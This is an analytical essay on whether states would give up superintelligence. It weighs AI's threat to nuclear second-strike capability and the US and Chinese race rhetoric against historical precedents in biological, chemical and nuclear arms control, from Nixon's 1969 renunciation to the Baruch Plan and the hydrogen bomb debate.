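Before nuclear weapons, a state with a much larger economy could usually overwhelm one with a smaller economy. Fearon illustrates how this changed with North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. He compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Faster economic growth does not change this unless it lets one side disarm the other.

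According to Pimpale, a country attempting a disarming strike has to prevent the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack, destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and fixed silos almost simultaneously, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders also have to overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Fearon thinks that AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to make this possible. An enormous number of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. For example, if a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten.

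*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble would be worth taking. A first strike pays only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where V is what the attacker gains by disarming its rival, π is the chance of success, D is the damage if the rival retaliates, and I is the cost of the attack. Leaving out I, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance would need a gain worth at least two thirds of the damage it risked. With a 90 per cent chance, it would need a gain worth a ninth. Few political aims are worth even a ninth of losing one's major cities. The paper goes on to assume that whoever gets AGI first will escape this calculation, because its rival will have no credible second strike left. That is the very point in dispute.

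The attacker would also have to know π, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could estimate it reliably without real tests. The victim can make the estimate harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes analyst Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine". A defender could use it to multiply decoys, for example. Fearon cites Geist's stronger claim that combining so many sensor readings accurately enough may be beyond any computer. Even if no computer can solve the problem exactly, good approximate solutions may exist, but they are little use to an attacker who must find every submarine.

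Disabling nuclear weapons by cyberattack seems no easier. Goldstein and Salib say the weapons rely on old and simple technology and aren't connected to a network, so hackers can't reach them directly. They are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon proposes isolating those systems more strictly, and notes that a cyberattack would disable them only temporarily unless the attacker followed up with a physical attack or overthrew the government.

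Pimpale accepts that missile defence has always been a losing strategy, because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on more missiles. He argues that AI could reverse this ratio. In his example, the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so adding missiles becomes futile.

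But that is a hundredfold fall in the cost of interceptors, and he forecasts a tenfold fall for military hardware. A tenfold fall would bring an interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as a missile. A much richer country could still win by outspending its rival, but the rival could use cheap decoys to offset that advantage. The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, so it fails if the rival can copy or steal the AI that made interceptors cheap. Fearon adds that even if missile defence became nearly perfect, states could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

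Fearon expects states to answer each threat with a countermeasure. The best reply is that countermeasures can take a long time, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out. The United States began building its new class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have been able to protect their nuclear forces until now because technology advanced slowly, and that automated weapons research could remove this safeguard. If one side's technology advanced by decades while the other was building a single submarine, the countermeasures could come too late.

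The attacker also faces delays, since it has to build sensors, missiles and interceptors in large numbers, and its rival would probably notice. The rival could respond in ways that take much less time than building a new fleet of submarines. It could put its forces on higher alert, let more people order a launch, or set up the "dead hand" systems that Goldstein and Salib describe, which fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. These measures would make accidental nuclear war more likely, so AI might make the world much more dangerous without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

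These arguments don't rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon questions the value of trying to define something we cannot conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair objection to ruling out a decisive advantage, but it gives little reason to expect one, because it applies equally to defences that nobody has thought of. Fearon argues that if AI could do literally anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

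The evidence therefore supports a small or moderate chance of a decisive advantage, mostly in scenarios where AI improves extremely fast and rivals are slow to notice. The expected gain can still be large, but it is much less than the gain from the "complete dominance" that Aschenbrenner predicts.

### Fear of a rival's advantage

A state can want superintelligence without wanting to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman explain this with defensive realism, the international relations theory that states mainly seek to survive. A government content with the present balance of power might still fear what a rival would do with a decisive advantage, and so try to build superintelligence first. The rival cannot be sure that the programme is defensive, and has the same reason to start its own.

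The fear can far exceed the real danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* summarizes an argument by Karl Mueller that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes, a government that disagrees with him might attack to prevent one. It wouldn't need to be confident, because most governments wouldn't willingly accept a 5 per cent chance of ending up at an enemy's mercy.

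Some American statements give rivals cause for concern. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. China or Russia might respond with a limited conventional or cyber attack on American data centres or chip factories, hoping the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a visible intelligence explosion could provoke a similar reaction.

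A state that wants superintelligence only out of fear would lose nothing under a joint ban that both sides trusted, because it needs that protection only if its rival might build superintelligence. Even without a ban, building superintelligence isn't the only defence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. It presents this as an alternative to winning the race, although it does not propose slowing AI down. For a frightened state, superintelligence is worth only the protection it adds to measures like these and a secure nuclear force. That may not be much if Fearon is right, but it would be a great deal if one side's weapons research sped up so much that the other couldn't keep up.

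### What governments say and what they fund

American officials often talk about AI as a race but seldom say what the winner would get. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, a real race has a finish line, and nobody speaks of a race for GDP. A government seeking a decisive advantage from superintelligence would be in such a race, but one seeking the biggest AI industry would be in ordinary competition. The second government could keep most of what it wanted under a ban that covered only superintelligence.

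The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to setting a definite technical goal. In 2024 it proposed a state programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which falls short of superintelligence. But in December 2024 Katzke and Futerman wrote that such ideas had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy, and that the dominant view was still that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China.

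The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. The plan mostly concerns industry, infrastructure and promoting American AI abroad. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's aims of "global AI dominance" and of dismantling unnecessary regulatory barriers. A government that wants its companies to lead the market could pursue both aims without superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This shows that he places great value on being ahead, but not what he thinks the winner will be able to do.

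His government has not behaved as if second place meant subjugation. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, who, according to Rendall and colleagues, included most of those working on AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

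Low public spending is weaker evidence than it seems, however. American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI infrastructure, so the US government might value superintelligence highly but see no need to fund a Manhattan Project for it. The chip sales are stronger evidence, because if the government were convinced that the first state to build superintelligence would rule the world, it would have little reason to sell its main rival the means to build it.

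China's public policy emphasizes using AI more than reaching superintelligence. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concluded that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

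The evidence on China comes from public sources, so it would not reveal a secret programme. Attitudes may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but writing a year later, they conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it.

On this evidence, both governments want to lead in AI, but neither has shown that it values superintelligence above everything states have given up before. That could change quickly if AI began to produce new weapons or one side saw the other start a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States already is. Superintelligence would then be worth more to both governments, even if neither had learned anything new about what it could do.

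## How much states gave up with biological weapons

People who think the world could give up superintelligence often cite biological weapons as a precedent. The United States renounced them in 1969, after working on them for more than 25 years, and in 1972 it signed a treaty that bans them worldwide. Premise 3 holds that past restraint succeeded only where those who practised it gave up little. The American renunciation meets most of the conditions for an exception, because the weapons were within reach, President Richard Nixon gave them up deliberately, and none of his successors has openly restarted the programme. To meet the last condition, Nixon's government must also have believed it was losing a large benefit, which is unusually easy to judge because records of its discussions have been declassified.

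### The American programme before 1969

The US programme began in 1942. By the end of the war, its centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland had about 250 buildings and 3,500 staff, according to The New York Review of Books. American officials gave several scientists from Japan's programme immunity from prosecution for war crimes in exchange for their data. The US government evidently valued the knowledge highly at that point.

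During the Cold War, the United States continued its biological weapons programme mainly because of the Soviet Union. Each superpower wanted biological and chemical weapons to deter the other from using them, according to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a collection of government records. In 1961 the United States began Project 112 to test what such weapons could achieve strategically. The project included at least fifty open-air trials between December 1962 and 1970, some of them in remote parts of the Pacific, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. It concluded that both kinds of weapon could serve "gradual deterrence". A biological or chemical attack would be a step between conventional and nuclear war, so the United States could resist a Soviet advance in Europe without immediately using nuclear weapons.

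Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme, rates the weapons' potential even higher. The reviewer writes that the secret trials showed the weapons could kill on a massive scale, and that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached fruition. A retired general who had headed the programme was equally confident, claiming in 1964 that spreading disease over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe.

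Field trials could show how far an agent would spread and how many people it might infect, but not whether an enemy would stop fighting or how it would respond. Nixon's advisers had to judge a weapon that probably worked but had no obvious use.

### The 1969 review

In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of both programmes to grow. The Vietnam War had made the public more hostile to them, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed 3,000 sheep.

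The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, summarized the arguments in October. They noted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but they called the agents unreliable and hard to control. They concluded that lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". As far as they knew, no country thought biological weapons important to its security. They considered the political damage from keeping a full arsenal unacceptable. Every agency opposed keeping one, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

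Nixon met his advisers on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the arsenal was cheap, that being unable to respond to a biological attack would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could be sure what the Soviet Union had. He said the American stockpile amounted to "pounds, not tons". He must have been leaving out crop diseases, since the staff's summary put the yearly replacement of wheat rust at 16 tons. The production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could start work within 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. Later in the meeting, though, Wheeler hardly defended the arsenal, saying that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence.

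A week later Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He allowed defensive research to continue. The United States therefore gave up its arsenal but kept much of the expertise needed to rebuild it, and by Wheeler's estimate it could have resumed production within about three years. A comparable arrangement for superintelligence would let states keep training researchers and building computers while promising never to build superintelligence itself.

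Wheeler told the meeting that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and that research, development and testing made up 80 per cent of the programme. If the $7 million was the other 20 per cent, the whole programme cost about $35 million a year, when the United States was spending roughly $80 billion a year on defence. A cheap weapon can still be valuable, but American leaders would probably have spent more than 0.05 per cent of the defence budget on biological weapons if they had thought these could win a war.

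### Why the weapons seemed expendable

Part of the explanation is that officials thought the weapons had little military value. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to incubate and a response in kind another two, so US retaliation would come about a month after the attack. The military also had agents meant to incapacitate people without killing them, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, remarked that these would kill anyone who didn't have two nurses to care for them.

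Some of the technical objections were overstated. DuBridge worried about epidemics, but Issues in Science and Technology dismisses the fear of global plagues because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. A footnote in the agencies' own paper, reprinted by Mauroni, claimed on the basis of tests that commanders could control the weapons' effects in anything short of a strategic attack. The objection about timing is stronger, because it applies even to a perfectly reliable agent. The United States had already ruled out using lethal biological weapons first, so it needed weapons for retaliation, and biological weapons were too slow for that. The staff thought incapacitating agents might help in a surprise attack on a poor and unprepared country, but did not consider this worth the political damage.

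Nuclear weapons provide another explanation. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon before the meeting reported the argument that the American nuclear arsenal already deterred a strategic biological attack. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, biological weapons would have killed people whom nuclear weapons were likely to kill anyway, so they added little even if they worked as designed.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons supports this explanation. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969) records that he separated the two programmes and kept lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Chemical weapons act quickly enough to matter on a battlefield, and supporters valued them as a response to chemical attack that was stronger than conventional weapons and less dangerous than nuclear ones. Project 112 had found a similar role for biological weapons,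 but by 1969 officials had chemical weapons for limited war and nuclear weapons for total war, which left little use for biological weapons.

American planners may also have wanted to keep biological weapons away from weaker states. A poor country that could never afford a nuclear arsenal might have used disease to threaten the United States, so a world without biological weapons would preserve the American advantage. Issues in Science and Technology finds this more plausible than Regis's suggestion that the dead sheep in Utah influenced Nixon, since a chemical weapon killed the sheep. According to the staff's summary, the agents were relatively cheap and almost any industrial nation could make them. But this motive is not among the four arguments in Kissinger's memorandum for restricting the programme to research. Renouncing the weapons also would not have stopped anyone else from making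 them, unless it led to a treaty or discouraged imitation. Officials may have considered the idea, but there is little evidence that it influenced them.

Nixon also expected to gain politically. He told his advisers that public relations were very important, and *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) describes him boasting afterwards that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have done the same. The White House's scientific advisers had already recommended destroying the stockpile, and the biologist Matthew Meselson had sent Kissinger, his former Harvard colleague, studies of the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so they probably did not consider it a great sacrifice.

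The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because they were poorly suited to retaliation and it had a nuclear arsenal. Public criticism explains why Nixon renounced them in 1969. On this evidence, the American renunciation fits premise 3.

### Whether the same reasons could apply to superintelligence

Few people expect superintelligence to be useless if it works, but people disagree about whether anyone could control it. The staff in 1969 objected that a commander could not predict or confine the effects of biological weapons, and the risk of losing control likewise makes superintelligence less attractive as a weapon. But biological weapons had only military uses, whereas people also want superintelligence for medicine, science and business. Developers also see unreliability as something to fix, as the Soviet Union did with the shortcomings of its biological weapons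 in the 1970s.

The nearest counterpart to the nuclear arsenal is the narrower AI that a ban would still allow. For anyone who favours a ban, the most useful lesson of the case is that states with a good enough substitute would lose little by giving up superintelligence, even if it worked perfectly. But the nuclear arsenal already existed in 1969 and was more destructive than the biological weapons it replaced, whereas nobody yet knows whether narrower AI could make superintelligence unnecessary.

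The fear of helping weaker states applies less well to superintelligence. At first it would probably require enormous data centres and scarce chips, so it would help rich states more than poor ones. Copying, theft and falling costs might later spread it to weaker states, and a powerful country that looked far enough ahead could prefer that nobody ever built it. But the leading AI power would have to give up the immediate advantage it expected in order to avoid losing it later, whereas a superpower could recognise the danger of biological weapons spreading without having to give up a period of supremacy.

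### The convention and the Soviet programme

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. Kissinger noted in a memorandum that the draft provided for investigations of complaints under the United Nations but no on-site inspections, and that no agency wanted to accept it as it stood. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, still had no inspection system. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but permits research for defence. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

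A government that had already destroyed its biological weapons lost nothing by signing the treaty, and American leaders believed that nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if Moscow cheated. They could therefore tolerate a treaty they couldn't verify. Signing an unverifiable treaty on superintelligence would be much riskier for a government that believed a single secret project could give a rival a decisive advantage.

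It is harder to explain why states without nuclear weapons gave up biological ones. More than 100 countries signed the convention in 1972, and most had no nuclear arsenal to make biological weapons redundant. Some gave up what might have been their only affordable way of threatening a superpower. But few had a biological weapons programme to close, and a country that threatened a nuclear power with disease would have invited devastating retaliation. Their decision to give up an option that most had never tried to use is therefore weak evidence against premise 3.

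The Soviet Union also signed, and had publicly proposed a ban on both chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a 1969 conversation about that proposal between Secretary of State William Rogers and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko. In April 1974, two years after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that ran a weapons programme behind a civilian front. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, around ten times the wartime staff of Camp Detrick, who worked on microbes engineered to resist antibiotics.

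In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior biologists, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than they had suspected. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed his account in 1992.

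The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so its violation counts against the claim that nuclear weapons made biological weapons worthless. Soviet leaders may have valued biological weapons more than the Americans did. If so, the case supports premise 3, because the United States gave up weapons it saw little value in, while the Soviet Union, which valued them more, cheated.

Soviet leaders may also have acted out of fear. Wampler describes why they suspected that the United States had never really stopped its own programme. American defensive research left room to study offensive uses, and in 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Biopreparat already existed by then, so the discovery can't explain why the agency began, though it may have helped to justify its growth.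 If the Soviet programme began out of fear, mutual inspections might have prevented it. The evidence doesn't show how much of the Soviet effort came from fear and how much from ambition, and people in a large organization with secret funding also have their own reasons to keep it going.

The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban for well over a decade, even though the military benefit was apparently modest. The expected benefits of superintelligence are far larger, so the temptation to cheat would presumably be stronger. This part of the Soviet case suggests that a permanent ban would be hard to maintain, particularly one that relies on trust.

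However, the convention survived. The United States did not rebuild its arsenal when it began to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating, or when the defectors confirmed its suspicions, and most other members have apparently kept to the treaty. The programme gave the Soviet Union little visible advantage, because a secret arsenal cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and using it against a nuclear power could have started a nuclear war. Other countries could therefore discover an enormous violation and still think the treaty worth keeping.

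The biological convention's value as a precedent for a ban on superintelligence depends on how dangerous a single violation would be. If one violator could gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of a system that then endangered everyone, a ban that almost every state obeyed could still fail completely. But if a secret project would bring only a temporary lead in science or industry, a ban could survive cheating, as the biological convention did.

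Governments have since tried to add inspections to the convention. A draft protocol would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept random visits to them, with challenge inspections at short notice where other states suspected a violation. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration found 37 serious problems with the draft and rejected it, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators, create a false sense of security and burden the country's pharmaceutical industry. So a government may resist inspections to protect a related legal industry, even when it places no value on the banned weapon. Inspectors looking for superintelligence would have to examine the AI industry, whose leading companies closely guard their models and methods.

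### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a harder test of premise 3, because armies had used them on a large scale and generals wanted to keep them. Both sides used poison gas in the First World War. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of Nixon's review, lists later uses in Abyssinia (by Italy), China (by Japan) and the war in Yemen.

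In the Second World War the main powers largely refrained from using chemical weapons on the battlefield, even though they had large stocks. President Franklin Roosevelt firmly opposed using them except as a deterrent, but his administration expanded production more than any other in American history. Wheeler told Nixon that nobody had ever started using chemical weapons against a country that also had them. That may be a slight oversimplification, but it helps explain the restraint. If both armies had to fight in masks and protective clothing, neither would gain much. These countries kept making the weapons, so they gave up less than they would have by forgoing them entirely.

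In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and its military leaders believed the Soviet Union was better prepared for chemical war in Europe. The Reagan administration later persuaded Congress to fund new production. President George H.W. Bush then cancelled the programme, expecting a global ban, and in 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike the biological treaty, the convention requires members to declare their stocks and admit international inspectors.

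The 1993 ban on chemical weapons comes closest to being an exception. Generals who cared little about biological weapons had argued for decades that they needed chemical weapons, but their governments gave up the chemical weapons anyway. The generals mostly wanted them to deter a chemical attack, though, and would no longer need them for that if their enemies disarmed too. The Cold War had also ended, so American commanders no longer had to prepare for a Soviet chemical attack in Germany. States therefore gave up much less in 1993 than the generals' arguments in 1969 would suggest.

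The Chemical Weapons Convention has not eliminated chemical weapons everywhere. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to its air force. Even so, *Chemical Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the convention with helping to create a clear taboo. Before the convention, both superpowers had been adding to their stocks, and Iraq had gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s.

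Inspections helped armies give up chemical weapons whose main purpose was to respond to an enemy's chemical weapons. They might also help governments give up superintelligence if those governments want it mainly because a rival might get it. They would do much less to persuade a government or company that wanted superintelligence for its own sake.

### What states thought they were giving up

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, American officials thought they were giving up a slow and uncertain means of retaliation that their other weapons made largely unnecessary. The United States was spending $7 million a year on agents and delivery systems, or roughly $60 million in today's money. The five companies that account for most spending on AI infrastructure plan to invest more than that every hour in 2026, though not all of it in pursuit of superintelligence. People also expect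 superintelligence to cure diseases, make companies rich and transform the economy, which nobody at the time expected of biological weapons.

Giving up biological weapons also met less opposition than giving up superintelligence would. No large industry depended on biological weapons, and the Joint Chiefs, who had the most reason to defend them, did so half-heartedly. Some of the richest companies in the world would oppose a president who tried to give up superintelligence, as would officials who thought the country's security depended on leading in AI.

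Biological weapons are therefore a poor counterexample to premise 3. They do not prove the premise either, because states that gave up something of little value might also give up something of great value. The Soviet programme comes closer to showing that they would refuse, but only if Soviet leaders acted mainly out of ambition. A government would see superintelligence as Nixon's advisers saw biological weapons only if it believed that narrower AI could already do most of what it wanted, or that no one could use a superintelligent system without losing control of it. In either case, it could want to give up superintelligence without having to sacrifice much.

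## Nuclear arms and missile defence, where the stakes were highest

The United States could give up biological weapons easily because it had nuclear ones. Giving up nuclear weapons would have been a much larger sacrifice, since many American leaders after 1945 thought the atomic bomb could win wars and settle diplomatic disputes. If a great power had permanently given up a weapon it expected to be decisive, premise 3 would be false. The closest offer came in 1946, when the United States proposed to hand its atomic bombs to an international authority.

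### The plan to hand over the atomic bomb

In early 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, how the world could control atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the answer. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because materials for a power station could also be used in a bomb. They proposed a United Nations agency that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, so that anyone else caught running one would obviously be breaking the rules. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would have most of them if the system collapsed.

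The consultants were among those who most wanted to give up the bomb, but they presented this as a modest sacrifice and did not think the United States would lose a permanent advantage. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they expected the country's position to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever Washington did, and thought international control would only speed this up. Sharing American theoretical knowledge might save a rival about a year, or no time at all. The existing plants would stay on American soil during the transition, leaving the United States in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

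The financier Bernard Baruch revised the plan and presented it to the UN in June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he justified the need for speed by explaining that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized the agency's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. This is the problem of breakout, in which a state leaves an agreement and reaches the forbidden technology before others can respond. Baruch also said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed a guarantee against other weapons, and even against war.

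Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying every existing one within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. The United States could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its scientific progress and about its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

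In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Neither government was ready to give up the bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945 and was still pursuing it in November 1946, when he approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspections. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up American ones. According to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the United States wanted its atomic deterrent because it was rapidly demobilizing its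 army while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

Better diplomacy would probably not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence, since inspectors who found Soviet atomic plants would also have found targets for American bombers. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but says that what they give up in arms control is largely symbolic. In 1946 it would have been more than symbolic, because the United States would have lost its arsenal and the Soviet Union would have lost the secrecy that protected its programme.

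The Baruch Plan therefore supports premise 3, but agreement was difficult partly because the United States already had the bomb. The two sides had to settle whether the Americans would disarm before or after the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors. No state has superintelligence yet, so a ban agreed before one does would not require anyone to give up an arsenal, although the leading developers would lose their head start.

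### Four years of monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a rare chance to compare the expected benefits of sole possession of a weapon with the actual ones. Some American officials thought it would let them dictate terms. Byrnes at first took a hard line with Moscow, but by December 1945 he supported international control, after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article by the physicist Herbert York, recounts that communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and that Mao Zedong's armies won the Chinese civil war in 1949. The first Soviet test ended the monopoly in August 1949.

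One reason the American nuclear monopoly achieved so little is that the United States had few bombs for most of it, with fewer than 20 in 1947, though more than 100 by 1949. Senior naval officers told Congress in 1949 that an atomic air offensive could not defeat the Soviet Union, although they also wanted some of the air force's budget. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from invading Western Europe, but nobody can be sure he would have tried without it. At best, the monopoly protected America's allies but did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

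The United States could have tried to make its nuclear monopoly permanent by force. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals who favoured this, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called on the United States to threaten war, and one listener recalled him arguing for an attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The American decision not to attack is the best candidate for an example of a great power forgoing a decisive advantage.

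However, American leaders did not think they were passing up their last chance. The public was tired of war, and many officials expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union. American leaders also expected the nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Some policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had made a better estimate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

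This is evidence against premise 2, because the atomic monopoly brought the leader less than it had expected and did not stop a determined, much poorer rival from quickly building its own bomb. Superintelligence could be different if it found and disabled rival projects by itself.

### The hydrogen bomb

In late 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, but neither had a hydrogen bomb. This makes the American decision to build one a closer parallel to superintelligence than the Baruch Plan was. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, whereas a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Its main fuel, a form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

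After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it, although it thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

Its argument was partly about marginal value. A bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The gap arises because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows as

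area ∝ energy^(2/3)

A thousandfold increase in energy therefore gives a hundredfold increase in the area destroyed. One very large hydrogen bomb could destroy as much area as 100 atomic bombs, and the United States already had more than 100. The committee could not tell which type would destroy an area more cheaply. Six of the eight members present argued that if the Soviet Union attacked with hydrogen bombs, reprisals with atomic bombs would be comparably effective. One of the six, Lee DuBridge, was Nixon's science adviser twenty years later, when similar reasoning about substitutes helped to end the biological weapons programme.

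The committee also objected that such a bomb would be useful mainly for killing civilians in vast numbers. The majority called the bomb a potential "weapon of genocide" and worried about the global effects of radioactivity from even a few explosions. But in the same report, the members recommended making more atomic weapons for battlefield use and studying how to expand production of bomb material.

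It is unclear whether the committee wanted to forgo the hydrogen bomb or only to pause. The majority wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", but added that the world would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes". Oppenheimer faced questions about this in 1954, at the hearing that ended his security clearance. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* quotes him saying the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Asked about the word "never", he agreed that the majority had used it.

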